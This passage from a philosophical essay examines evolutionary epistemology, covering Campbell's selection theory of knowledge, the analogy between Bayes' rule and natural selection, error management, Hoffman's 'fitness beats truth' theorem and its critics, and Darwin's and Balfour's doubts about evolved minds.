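Donald Campbell, the psychologist who formulated hypothetical realism, gave the most developed account of such a resemblance. His slogan, from an address on biological and social evolution, was blind variation and systematic selective retention. Variation is blind when trials are produced without foreknowledge of which will succeed. According to Heylighen's *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1995), Campbell built on this by adding that an animal can use the useful knowledge it has retained to reject bad trials before the environment does. Campbell called this knowledge a vicarious selector because it stands in for selection by the environment. A selector can also vary and be selected by another above it, so the selectors form a nested hierarchy.

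At the bottom of the hierarchy, poison selects among plant-eating animals by killing those that eat the wrong plants. If many poisons are bitter, animals that dislike bitterness will leave more offspring, and their descendants can spit out a bitter leaf instead of dying from it. Taste then does some of the selecting that poison did before. An animal that remembers what the bitter leaves looked like can avoid them without tasting them again, so memory replaces some of the tasting. A person can also reject a plan to eat an unfamiliar berry by imagining what might happen. At each stage, a safer test replaces a more dangerous one, though the safer test can be wrong, since some bitter leaves are harmless and some poisons aren't bitter.

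If Campbell is right, the way people think has something in common with the process that produced them. According to Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), Campbell claimed that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". On this view, anyone who goes beyond what they already know must fumble, and can only see afterwards which attempts were improvements. Cziko worries that this makes the theory true by definition. He answers that this would not make it false, and that the theory can also take a form that evidence could count against.

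In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) writes that psychologists have argued for more than half a century without settling whether creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, perhaps because neither side defined "creativity" and "blindness" properly. He proposes describing each idea by how likely the person was to come up with it, how useful it turned out to be and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Blindness is then a matter of degree. A plumber who starts with the repair that usually works is hardly searching blindly, while one who has never seen such a leak may be.

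The hierarchy itself suggests that thought becomes less like natural selection towards the top. As Heylighen notes, trials no longer have to be blind once retained knowledge can guide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two theories that may offer closer parallels. The "neural Darwinism" of Gerald Edelman and Jean-Pierre Changeux explains the development of each brain by selection among neural structures. B. F. Skinner's theory is that actions spread or die out in an individual's behaviour depending on their consequences. The fact that brains evolved is not enough to support these theories, because an organ can evolve by selection without working by selection, as the heart did. The evidence has to come from studies of brains and behaviour.

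A resemblance between our thinking and natural selection may not show that our thinking mirrors the process that produced it. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, describe variation and selection as the form of explanation best suited to cases where one thing fits another. If anything without foresight has to search by trial and error, then so would a mind with a completely different origin. If a god made a mind all at once and put it in our world with little knowledge of it, that mind would also try things and keep what worked, and its thinking would resemble natural selection as closely as ours does. But it would not mirror the process that made it, because that process involved no selection. Mirroring requires the resemblance to depend on the thing mirrored, and Campbell's theory gives little reason to think that our trial and error depends in this way on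 our having evolved.

### Riedl's inborn hypotheses

The Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl held that patterns of thought copy patterns in nature. Wuketits lists four expectations that Riedl thought were inborn. Riedl called them hypotheses, though an animal can have them without being aware of them.

- An expectation becomes more probable the more often experience has confirmed it.
- If objects or events are similar, one can ignore their differences.
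- If one kind of event constantly follows another, the earlier kind probably causes the later.
- The more features objects share, the more likely they are to serve the same purpose.

Riedl thought that the expectation about purposes was the most recent, and that worms, snails and even most vertebrates lack it.

As Hahlweg explains Riedl's view, these expectations would be useless in complete chaos, because reasoning from past cases to future ones works only where there are regularities. In a perfectly regular world, animals would need no other method. Our world is somewhere in between, so selection should favour animals that also learn when the method is likely to fail. This explains why the four expectations would match regularities in an animal's surroundings. But they don't describe natural selection, and an animal could have all four without any idea that species change.

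Riedl's work also gives a reason to doubt that thought replays the process that led to it. According to a foreword to one of his books, cognition runs in the opposite direction to development. In biology, for example, ancestors came before their descendants, but biologists met the living descendants first and had to work backwards to the ancestors.

### Natural selection and Bayes' rule

For one part of each, the resemblance between selection and learning is exact. One side of the comparison is the familiar formula for a type's next share of a population, given its present share, its fitness and the average fitness:

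*p′* = *p* × *w* / *w̄*.

This is the replicator equation in its step-by-step form. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives the confidence a person should have in a hypothesis *H* after learning some evidence *E*:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E*).

Here P(*H*) is the person's prior confidence in the hypothesis, P(*E* given *H*) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*E*) is how probable the evidence was overall. The two formulas have the same form. P(*H*) corresponds to the type's share of the population, P(*E* given *H*) to its fitness, and P(*E*) to average fitness.

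Suppose that two types are equally common and have fitness 3 and 1. The average fitness is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the fitter type's share rises to 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75 in the next generation. Suppose also that someone tosses a coin to choose between two bags of marbles. In one bag 60% of the marbles are red, and in the other 20% are. The chance of drawing a red marble is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If they draw one, their confidence that they have the first bag should rise from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75. The results agree because only the ratio matters, and it is 3 to 1 in both cases. After another generation, the fitter type's share will be 0.9. If the person puts the marble back and draws red again, their confidence should also be 0.9.

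The shared formula doesn't show that evolution reasons, or that reasoning is evolution inside the head, because it applies to anything whose parts grow by different factors and whose shares have to add up to one. Savings split between two funds follow it too, though they don't mirror natural selection or know anything. If someone puts £100 into each fund, and one triples while the other stays the same, the funds will make up 75% and 25% of their savings.

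The match also has limits. A population's shares can change even if no individual does, because some individuals have more offspring, whereas in the marble case one person considers both hypotheses and changes their mind. Fitness can also depend on how common a type is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of customs that people copy because they are already common. But the percentage of red marbles in a bag doesn't rise when someone becomes more confident that they have picked that bag. Finally, both formulas describe only selection among existing options, since a type with no share of the population stays at zero, as does a hypothesis in which a person has no confidence. They leave out the blind variation that Campbell considered equally important.

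Whether people actually follow Bayes' rule is a separate question. If they do, it may be because the rule is a good way to learn from evidence, in which case the mind that a god made all at once would also have reason to follow it.

### Whether resemblance amounts to knowledge

Even if thinking resembles natural selection because of how we evolved, the resemblance wouldn't give anyone knowledge of natural selection. If it did, Aristotle would have known about natural selection, since his brain had evolved in the same way as Darwin's.

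The same goes for Hahlweg's sandstone cliffs, which store information about ancient winds but know nothing. Hahlweg thinks evolutionary epistemologists should try to explain how subjects who know things arose from systems that only store information.

One difference may be whether a creature can use the information it has. In 1997 the philosopher William Harms built a model of bumblebee learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He measured how much information the bees' sensors, foraging behaviour and preferences carried about their environment. He found that the behaviour could carry information that went partly unused, and that the bees could come to use it if their sensors took on a new role in forming preferences.

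Some biologists define knowledge much more broadly. Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, argues that all organisms are cognitive agents and that there is no fundamental difference between the observing capacities of bacteria and humans. In his account, sugar dissolved in water is potential information, which becomes actual when bacteria detect the sugar and respond to it. Even if we accept this, it does not support the argument for reflexivity. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses information about sugar. Its genes also carry information about its ancestors, but it doesn't use them to find out about its ancestors, so by Slijepcevic's standard that information remains potential until a biologist uses the genes to study the bacterium's ancestry.

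He also reports a claim by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that would help the argument more. Rosen held that every living system contains predictive models of itself as well as of its environment. An animal that reaches for food, for example, may need to predict where its own limb will be. If Rosen was right, all organisms represent themselves in some way, though this leaves open how well they could do so. But predicting a limb's movement doesn't require information about how limbs evolved, so Rosen's claim is about the present knower, not the processes that produced it.

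### From the mind to any piece of knowledge

Raimbault's conclusion covers *any* knowledge structure, which is a much stronger claim than that some knowledge is reflexive. Even if a mind as a whole mirrored its own history, its individual beliefs might not. For example, the knowledge that a kettle is hot is about the kettle, and the knowledge that 17 is prime is about a number.

Other animals are an even clearer case. Wuketits argues that leopards must perceive antelopes realistically, since leopards would otherwise have died out, and he regards this as knowledge that selection has stored in their genes. Yet he also writes that only humans consciously reflect on their own existence. So although he thinks evolution is a process of gaining knowledge, he would not say that a leopard consciously knows anything about itself or its origins.

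A defender of the argument might reply that everything people know bears the marks of the mind that produced it. That may be true, but knowledge can bear those marks and still be about something else, as a landscape can show its painter's brushwork and still be a picture of a valley. If "reflexive" only means bearing traces of an origin, it may well apply to all knowledge, but it also applies to footprints. Raimbault defines reflexive knowledge as knowledge of itself and its own conditions, which requires more than traces. The argument seems to establish the weak meaning and then rely on the strong one.

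Raimbault is more careful about this elsewhere in the chapter. He mentions the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought that science has to be reflexive because scientific knowledge is social by nature. But Raimbault adds that the question remains open for disciplines that don't study human beings or their societies. If it is open for chemistry, then nobody has yet shown that all knowledge must be reflexive.

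### The argument from scope

A simpler argument leads to a weaker conclusion. A theory about all evolved knowers applies to the people who hold it, because they are evolved knowers too. This argument is valid whether their minds mirror natural selection, their ancestors' environment or nothing at all.

Raimbault comes close to this argument when he writes that a discipline becomes reflexive as soon as the people who produce its knowledge are among the subjects it could study. In his most modest description of evolutionary epistemology, which Wuketits quotes, Campbell says a theory of knowledge should at least be "compatible with man's status as a product of biological and social evolution". That is enough to make the theory reflexive, because theorists are also products of evolution. Campbell's bolder claim about blind variation applies to his own theory too. If all genuine increases in knowledge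 come from blind variation and selective retention, and his theory is a genuine increase in knowledge, then he must have arrived at it that way.

People who disagree about whether knowledge mirrors the world can still accept the argument from scope. Gontier and Bradie (2021), in *Evolutionary Epistemology*, describe schools of thought that, like von Glasersfeld, ask whether evolved knowledge works, not whether it corresponds to an outer world. Supporters of these views also evolved, so if they are right about what knowledge is, their account must apply to their own knowledge of evolution.

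But the argument covers only some theories and the people who hold them. A theory about frogs does not apply to the zoologist who holds it, and Newton's law of gravitation applied to his body but not to how he discovered it. Only a theory about knowers, or about something that includes them, has implications for its own discovery. A creature without such a theory, such as Wuketits's leopard, can know many things without the argument applying to it.

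Even people who hold such a theory may fail to apply it to themselves. To apply it, they must also believe that they are among the creatures it describes, and they must draw the conclusion. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted the theory for other animals but came to think that it could not explain the higher powers of the human mind, which included the powers he had used to discover it.

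So evolved knowers need not have reflexive knowledge. But those who accept that selection shaped all minds cannot consistently exempt their own, either from the theory or from any faults it leads them to expect. If biologists conclude that evolved minds are too quick to see purposes in nature, for example, they have a reason to re-examine their own writing about what eyes, hooves and beliefs are for.

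## When natural selection favours true beliefs, and when it does not

To know which faults to expect in evolved minds, we need to know when true beliefs help an organism to reproduce. Biologists and philosophers study this with simple models, in which the world can be in different states and an organism's response to each state affects its fitness. In many of these models, selection favours the more accurate organisms, but in others it favours organisms that make more mistakes than their rivals while avoiding those that would most reduce their fitness.

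### When it pays to respond to evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model with two states of the environment, S₁ and S₂, and two responses, R₁ and R₂. Suppose a bird is looking for seeds on a lawn. In S₁ the lawn is safe, and in S₂ there is a cat nearby. The bird can stay (R₁) or fly away (R₂). W₁₂ is the bird's fitness if it makes response 1 in state 2, and the other combinations are labelled the same way. The bird listens for rustling, but sometimes it flees from the wind and sometimes it ignores a cat.

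Listening is better than always staying if what the bird gains from its justified flights outweighs what it loses through needless ones. This gives the entry's condition:

Pr(R₂ given S₂) / (1 − Pr(R₁ given S₁)) > Pr(S₁)(W₁₁ − W₂₁) / ((1 − Pr(S₁))(W₂₂ − W₁₂)).

The left side is the bird's rate of detecting cats divided by its rate of false alarms. The right side compares what the bird loses by fleeing needlessly with what it loses by ignoring a cat, each weighted by how often the bird could make that mistake.

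The entry presents this as a test against both always staying and always fleeing, but it covers only the first. To beat always fleeing, what the bird gains by staying when it is safe must outweigh what it loses to the cats it misses:

Pr(R₁ given S₁) / (1 − Pr(R₂ given S₂)) > (1 − Pr(S₁))(W₂₂ − W₁₂) / (Pr(S₁)(W₁₁ − W₂₁)).

Suppose a cat is nearby 10% of the time, a needless flight reduces a bird's fitness by 1 unit, ignoring a cat reduces it by 100, and the bird flees from harmless noises 30% of the time. If it detects 95% of cats, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 for needless flights plus 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 for missed cats, or 0.77. A bird that always flees loses 0.9 on average, so the bird does better by listening. But if it detects only 90% of cats, its average loss is 1.27, and it would do better to always flee. The two strategies do equally well at a detection rate of 93.7%.

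| What the bird does | Correct responses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 90% | 10 |
| Always flees | 10% | 0.9 |
| Listens, and detects 95% of cats | 72.5% | 0.77 |
| Listens, and detects 90% of cats | 72% | 1.27 |

The bird that always stays is right most often but does worst by far. The bird that always flees is usually wrong, yet it does better than one that listens and is right 72% of the time. In practice, a bird that always flees never feeds on that lawn. The model also assumes that detection uses no resources. If maintaining good ears and the brain to use them used more than 0.13 units per visit, always fleeing would beat even the better listener.

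Natural selection favours animals whose responses depend on the facts only if the best response varies with the facts and the animals can tell the facts apart well enough without losing too much fitness in doing so.

### Error management

Evidence usually comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a "sea moss" that grows spines when it detects a chemical from predatory sea slugs. Spines take resources to grow, and a higher concentration of the chemical indicates more danger, so there is a best concentration at which to start growing them. The bird has the same problem with louder and quieter rustling. If *p* is the probability that a noise comes from a cat, fleeing is worthwhile when 100 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. A bird with the best threshold will therefore flee from many noises that are almost certainly the wind.

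The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle apply this reasoning, known as error management, to human judgement. When one kind of mistake has long been more harmful than the opposite kind, selection can favour a bias towards the less harmful one, even if people then make more mistakes in total. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) gives fever, coughing and disgust as bodily examples. It also describes a common explanation of superstition, that people detect patterns too readily because missing a real cause was worse for their ancestors than believing in an imaginary one.

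But biased behaviour need not come from biased belief. Boudry and colleagues credit this point to Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson and illustrate it with seat belts. People fasten them without believing they are about to crash, because a small chance of a terrible outcome is reason enough. The bird might likewise flee from a noise while accurately registering only a 2% chance of a cat.

Selection acts on what the bird does, so in this situation an accurate estimate with a cautious policy is as good as an exaggerated estimate with an ordinary policy. The two differ once the bird uses the same estimate for another decision. For example, someone who greatly overestimates the danger of driving will wear a seat belt but may also refuse to drive a sick child to hospital, while someone with an accurate estimate can wear the seat belt and still drive the child.

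Perception can also be biased and still informative. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), a commenter mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and is safer for it. If the animal reduced every distance by a third, its perceptions of distance would all be false, but they would still track the truth because they would vary with the predator's actual distance. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help people tell things apart.

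### False beliefs that help because of their content

In 2009 McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether any false beliefs are adaptive in themselves. To qualify, a false belief must have helped people regularly, and it must have helped because of what they believed. Most false beliefs clearly don't qualify. Some delusions result from brain damage, and many ordinary mistakes come from systems that work well on the whole but have limited information. A false belief that happens to save one person's life doesn't count either, nor does cautious behaviour combined with an accurate belief. Of the candidates they considered, McKay and Dennett thought only positive illusions qualified. These are the mildly inflated views that many people have of their own abilities and prospects, which may keep them trying when someone with a more accurate view would give up.

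Cooperation may be another case in which selection favours false beliefs. Salahshour (2025), in *Perceptual Rationality*, models a game in which each member of a group can put 1 unit into a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally. With five players and a factor of 3, each player gets back only 0.6 of their own contribution, so they lose 0.4 by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet if all five contribute, each gains 2. Players in the model reason perfectly about costs and benefits, but they may misperceive them, and their perceptions evolve. Those who believe they will get back at least what they put in will contribute. Players with different perceptions can then coexist, with some exploiting others.

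*Evolving useful delusions* (2014) also finds that misperceived payoffs can support cooperation. It adds that if one cooperator saw the payoffs accurately, she could exploit her neighbours and do better in the short term. The misperception therefore mainly benefits her community.

These models probably don't have to be about false beliefs. A player who knows that contributing costs 0.4 but cares about the other players will act the same way as the deluded player. Salahshour allows for this, since the evolving traits in the model can stand for social values as well as cognitive biases. To find out which of these real people have, psychologists would need to test what cooperators believe about the costs, not just observe them cooperating.

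### The theorem that fitness beats truth

The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks selection works against accurate perception almost everywhere. *The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, compares what we perceive to a computer desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder although the computer stores them on different parts of the disk, and the user is better off not having to think about it. Similarly, reality may be nothing like the objects we see in space and time.

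Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested this idea with simulated contests they called interface games. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the logic with a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and the frog sees every pool as either red or green. One frog sees levels 1 to 6 as red and the rest as green, so its colours preserve the order of the levels. Choosing between a red pool and a green one, it does best with red, for an average payoff of 11. Another frog sees levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red. It can't tell very fresh water from very salty water, but it gets an average payoff of 17.6 by choosing green.

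In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, John Hummel objects that contests like this give the "veridical" organism a useless perceptual system. The first frog loses because its two colours divide the levels in the wrong place for laying eggs. A frog that saw all 11 levels in order could choose level 6 whenever it was available and do better than both frogs.

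A later theorem avoids this objection by giving both organisms the same perceptual system. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues assume a finite set of percepts, a world whose states have fixed probabilities, and a rule for how likely each state is to cause each percept. A fitness function gives the payoff of each state for a particular organism in a particular condition, such as a hungry lion looking for food. Both organisms have all this built in but differ in how they choose.

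- The Truth organism works out which state most probably caused each percept. It then chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- The Fitness-only organism works out the average fitness that goes with each percept, counting every state that could have caused it in proportion to its probability. It chooses the percept with the highest average.

The paper gives an example with three foods and two percepts, A and B.

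| Food | How common | Chance of causing A | Chance of causing B | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

A most likely comes from the second food, which has a fitness value of 4, and B from the third, which has a value of 3, so the Truth organism always chooses A. But B comes from the excellent first food one time in 5, and A only one time in 13. The average fitness is therefore 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so the Fitness-only organism chooses B and outcompetes the Truth organism.

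The Fitness-only organism can never do worse on average with a free choice, because it chooses the highest average by definition. The theorem is about how often it does strictly better and drives its rival to extinction in a large population. Prakash and colleagues put the probability of this, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, at no less than

(|*X*| − 3) / (|*X*| − 1),

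where |*X*| is the number of percepts. With 11 percepts the bound is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the number grows.

The derivation of this bound is weak. With *n* percepts, the proof divides the *n* ways the organisms can make the same first choice by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, which gives a probability of agreement of 2/(*n* − 1). But each of those pairs consists of two different percepts, so the cases of agreement aren't among them. With two percepts, as in the food example, the formula gives a probability of 2, which is impossible.

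The proof also treats every combination of choices as equally likely, on the grounds that fitness and probability need not be related. Yet both organisms use the same fitness function and the same probabilities. If each percept covers a narrow range of similar states with similar payoffs, the most probable state will have roughly the average fitness, and the organisms will usually agree. So we can't infer from the bound how often they would differ in nature.

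The larger problem is that the winning Fitness-only organism doesn't ignore the truth. To calculate its averages, it must know the probability of each state of the world given each percept. The Truth organism calculates the same probabilities but keeps only the highest. In the example of the bird on the lawn, the Truth organism would decide that a faint rustle is probably the wind and stay, while the Fitness-only organism would remember the small chance of a cat and flee. As with error management, it can be foolish to act only on the most likely possibility, but a creature that keeps track of all the possibilities has more information about the world.

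Prakash and colleagues say that they put both organisms in this framework only to compare them. In their own view, perception involves no inference to states of an objective world, and need not resemble that world at all. This may be true, but the theorem gives it little support, because the winning organism also works with the probabilities of those states. (If it is true, it may also undermine the evolutionary theory that the argument starts from, which is a separate problem.)

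A 2020 companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, argues that payoffs don't generally preserve the structure of the world. The frog's payoffs, for example, rise and then fall as the water gets saltier. If 11 different payoffs were assigned at random to the 11 salt levels, the chance that they would rise steadily would be about 1 in 40 million. The paper concludes that selection can't support accurate perception unless payoffs are strongly restricted, and that we would have to justify those restrictions without circularity. But real payoffs aren't assigned at random. Slightly saltier water usually has slightly different effects on an egg, because the effects depend on chemistry. Appealing to chemistry assumes that some of our knowledge of the world is correct, but any argument from natural selection also assumes this.

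### Many goals and one perceptual system

The frog also has to eat, and Berke and colleagues suppose that the best fly larvae live in fresh water. If the payoff for feeding is 20 at the lowest salt level and falls by 2 with each step, red and green pools are each worth 10 on average to the frog that sees levels 4 to 8 as green, so its colours don't help it choose where to feed. For the frog whose colours preserve the order of salt levels, red pools average 15 and green ones 4. Which frog does better overall depends on how much each task matters and how often it comes up.

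A frog could escape the problem if pools looked different to it when it was hungry. But Berke and colleagues point out that human perception doesn't seem to change with our goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them. Psychologists disagree about how far this independence goes, so Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on it.

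Their simulations use 11 levels of a resource and two colours, red and green. Each run starts with 1,000 organisms that assign colours to levels at random. In every generation, each organism makes 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 options. It always knows the payoffs for the current task and chooses the colour with the higher average payoff, but it can't change which levels look red or green. Organisms that collect more produce more offspring, and when an organism reproduces, each level's colour has a 0.1% chance of switching. An organism counts as veridical if its colours divide the levels at a single point, which is true of only about 1% of the possible colour patterns.

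After 1,500 generations with one task, the most common type of organism was veridical in only 8% of runs, much as in the earlier interface games. The figure was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The payoffs in these runs were random and often similar, which may be why so many tasks were needed. In another set of runs, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied how much the two payoff curves overlapped. Veridical organisms won 91% of the time when the curves overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. When the tasks were almost identical, non-veridical organisms won 90% of the time.

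Berke and colleagues conclude that people perceive the world as it is. This goes well beyond their simulations, in which a creature counts as veridical even if it can only tell "low" from "high". The result also depends on similar amounts of a resource having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, no way of dividing up the amounts would have an advantage. They expect the same result when organisms perceive several dimensions, provided there are many more tasks than dimensions, because with fewer tasks an organism could devote one dimension to each. They accept that Hoffman's theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle that has only one use for its ball of dung.

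In March 2026, Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplied proofs to go with these simulations. For any two states of the world, *w*₁ and *w*₂, Dalla Riva takes the difference between their values for each task, squares it, and averages over all the tasks:

*σ*²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = average of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²,

where *f*(*w*) is the value of state *w* for a task, and common or important tasks count for more. If *σ*² is zero, an organism loses nothing by perceiving the two states as the same. If it is above zero, treating them as the same makes the organism worse at estimating what they are worth. For egg-laying, salt levels 3 and 9 are both worth 10, so *σ*² is zero. For feeding, they are worth 16 and 4. If the tasks matter equally, *σ*² is (0 + 144) / 2 = 72, and the frog now has a reason to tell the levels apart.

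Dalla Riva proves that an organism avoids all such losses exactly when it distinguishes every pair of states that some task requires it to distinguish, which is possible only if it has enough percepts. New tasks can add necessary distinctions but never remove any. If there are too few percepts, the best system merges the states whose confusion causes the smallest losses. In a very large population, selection moves towards the best system that mutation can reach. The theory also implies that a system tuned to fitness can win when there is only one task, as Hoffman argues.

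Dalla Riva calls a system that makes all the necessary distinctions ecologically veridical. The term is easy to misunderstand, because a frog with 11 colours could assign them to the salt levels in any order and still be ecologically veridical. The proofs therefore support the claim that selection favours telling relevant states apart, but they don't show that our percepts resemble those states or preserve their order. Showing that would take an argument about how animals use percepts. For example, preserving order might help a frog to learn if it could then guess the value of an unfamiliar pool from the values of slightly fresher and slightly saltier ones.

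### Which information is worth having

An organism can have more information about the world and still do worse at a task, if the information is less relevant to it. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Does Less Information Pay?* with a world of four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11), in which an organism has to report the first digit. An organism that can only tell the states starting with 0 from those starting with 1 has one bit of information and is always right. One that can identify 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10 has 1.5 bits on average but is right at most 75% of the time.

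There are 15 ways to group the four states. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every pair of groupings on three tasks and every combination of those tasks. The less informative grouping did better in 60 of the 735 comparisons and the more informative one in 296. In the rest, the two groupings tied or were equally informative. When one grouping kept all the other's distinctions and added more, the finer grouping did better in 90 comparisons on the three single tasks, equally well in 45 and never worse. An organism that chooses its responses well can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need. So if extra information takes no extra resources, a less informative grouping that does better does so because it includes a distinction its rival lacks.

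This can change when telling states apart uses resources. An organism that distinguishes all four states can always report the first digit correctly, while one that can only tell 11 from the rest is right 75% of the time. The first organism has two more categories, so if each one reduces fitness by more than an eighth of what a correct answer adds, the second does better despite its mistakes. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) likewise treats both errors and processing as reducing an organism's fitness. Selection can then stop improving perception well before it is perfect.

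Information that seems useless may also become useful later. Angelucci et al. argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that such information raises fitness in a changing environment, up to a point, even when a rival uses the same number of bits. Prakash and colleagues think that change makes no difference to their theorem, because both organisms face the same fitness function at any moment. But they assume that the organisms know the new function as soon as it applies. To recalculate its averages, the Fitness-only organism also needs to know which states of the world its percepts are likely to come from. If it had stored only the old averages, it would have to start again.

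### Where truth is how belief serves fitness

The philosophers John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths think that our ways of forming beliefs contribute to fitness by tracking the truth, so they reject the choice between evolving for truth and evolving for fitness. As Vlerick and Broadbent summarise the argument in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, it makes no sense to ask whether a bird's wing evolved for flying or "merely" for fitness, since flying is how the wing contributes to fitness. Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick agree that evolution "does care about truth", and McKay and Dennett wrote that "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

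The comparison shows that truth and fitness need not conflict, but it does not show that beliefs help by being true. Biologists had to study squirrels and peacocks to learn that squirrels' tails help them balance while peacocks' tails help them attract mates. Beliefs might also help in different ways. A belief must be true to help by guiding someone to water, but even a false belief might help by keeping up their spirits or making them a more trusted member of a group.

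Wilkins and Griffiths also argue that biases don't show that selection is unaffected by whether beliefs are true. Vlerick and Broadbent explain that the human brain uses up to 20% of the body's oxygen, so perfect accuracy would take too much energy. A quick rule that is sometimes wrong may even produce more true beliefs overall, because it leaves time and energy for other questions. One such rule is to ignore how common something is when that rarely affects the answer.

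This works for biases that save effort, but not for every bias. In the bird's case, staying every time gives the most correct responses but is the worst policy. If error management biases what the bird believes as well as what it does, it avoids dangerous mistakes by making the bird's beliefs less accurate. Boudry and colleagues add that a belief isn't reasonable just because an adaptive bias produced it. Someone who thinks that every rustle is a predator may have this tendency because it helped their ancestors survive, but they are still wrong about most rustles.

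The case that natural selection favours true beliefs is strongest where our ancestors had to act on the same facts in many ways and soon suffered for their mistakes. The clearest example is spatial perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that seeing requires an accurate internal model of an animal's surroundings, so in this case "fitness needs truth". A person uses the position of a rock to walk round it, hide behind it, sit on it and tell someone else where it is, and no single distortion would help with all of these. Much the same is true of beliefs about what is edible, which animals are dangerous and what happened yesterday. It is probably also true of beliefs about other people's intentions, although one kind of error about whether a stranger is hostile does far more harm than the other, so we should expect some bias.

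Wilkins and Griffiths say that in everyday matters organisms get "as much relevant truth as they can afford". Vlerick and Broadbent accept this for common-sense beliefs, such as the beliefs that there is an external world and that other people have minds, as long as our surroundings haven't changed too much since these ways of thinking evolved. They deny that it holds for every belief our minds produce. Selection couldn't favour accurate beliefs about atoms among people whose lives never depended on having such beliefs, so scientific beliefs need some other justification.

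The case that natural selection favours true beliefs is also weak for flattering beliefs about oneself and for beliefs that mainly hold a group together, where an error may do no harm or even help. For example, a false belief that a spirit lives in the river may not shorten a person's life, and may help them get on with neighbours who share it, whereas a mistake about where the river is would leave them thirsty.

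## Whether an evolutionary account of the mind undermines itself

Our ancestors had no need to know where species come from, so selection can't have favoured people for being right about that. Some philosophers go further and argue that anyone who thinks an unguided process produced the human mind loses every reason to trust that mind, and therefore every reason to believe in the process.

### Darwin's doubt and Balfour's argument

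Philosophers who argue this way often quote Charles Darwin's letter of 3 July 1881 to William Graham, who had recently published *The Creed of Science*. Darwin did not accept Graham's claim that natural laws imply purpose, but he thought the book expressed his own "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. He then added that "the horrid doubt always arises" whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals are at all trustworthy, and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

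Darwin's doubt comes directly after a conviction about the whole universe, and he probably meant it to cover only convictions of that kind. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, finds the same thought in several of his other writings. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the question of design was too deep for human beings, and that "a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton". In his autobiography he wondered whether we can trust a mind with such origins when it draws "such grand conclusions" as the existence of God. On 28 August 1881 he told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he could not doubt that the human mind had developed from an animal's, and that he therefore had little faith in human intuitions. As Wollen points out, Darwin would have been contradicting himself if he had meant that evolution casts doubt on every belief. The letter to Farrer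 also expresses pride in what science had achieved over the previous half century.

Graham made the good objection that evolution didn't seem to strengthen the case against human intuitions. He could think of many arguments against them, such as that people agree less about what they intuit than about what they see, but he couldn't see how evolution made those arguments any stronger. Our ability to reason also developed from that of animals, and nobody thought this made it suspect. Darwin could have answered that people often find out when they have reasoned badly about where an animal is hiding, while nothing happens to someone who is wrong about why the universe exists. But then grand conclusions are suspect because nothing corrects them, and our descent from animals matters only because it explains why we aren't equipped for them.

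Two years earlier Arthur Balfour, later British prime minister, had published an argument that does apply to every belief. Oppy, in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, quotes the central passage. People who accept evolution start from ultimate beliefs (for example, trust in the senses) and infer that there is a natural order which produces all beliefs, including the ultimate ones. But given that order, Balfour thought, any particular belief must be doubtful. He called this position "self-destructive", because the reasons for doubting the ultimate beliefs depend on those beliefs being certain.

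Oppy answers that believing in evolution doesn't require certainty. A person only has to find it plausible enough, and more plausible than its competitors. This answers Balfour's version of the argument, but the argument can be made without appealing to certainty. If the natural order made it *unlikely* that our starting beliefs were true, even someone who never claimed to be certain of them would have reason to doubt them.

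### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

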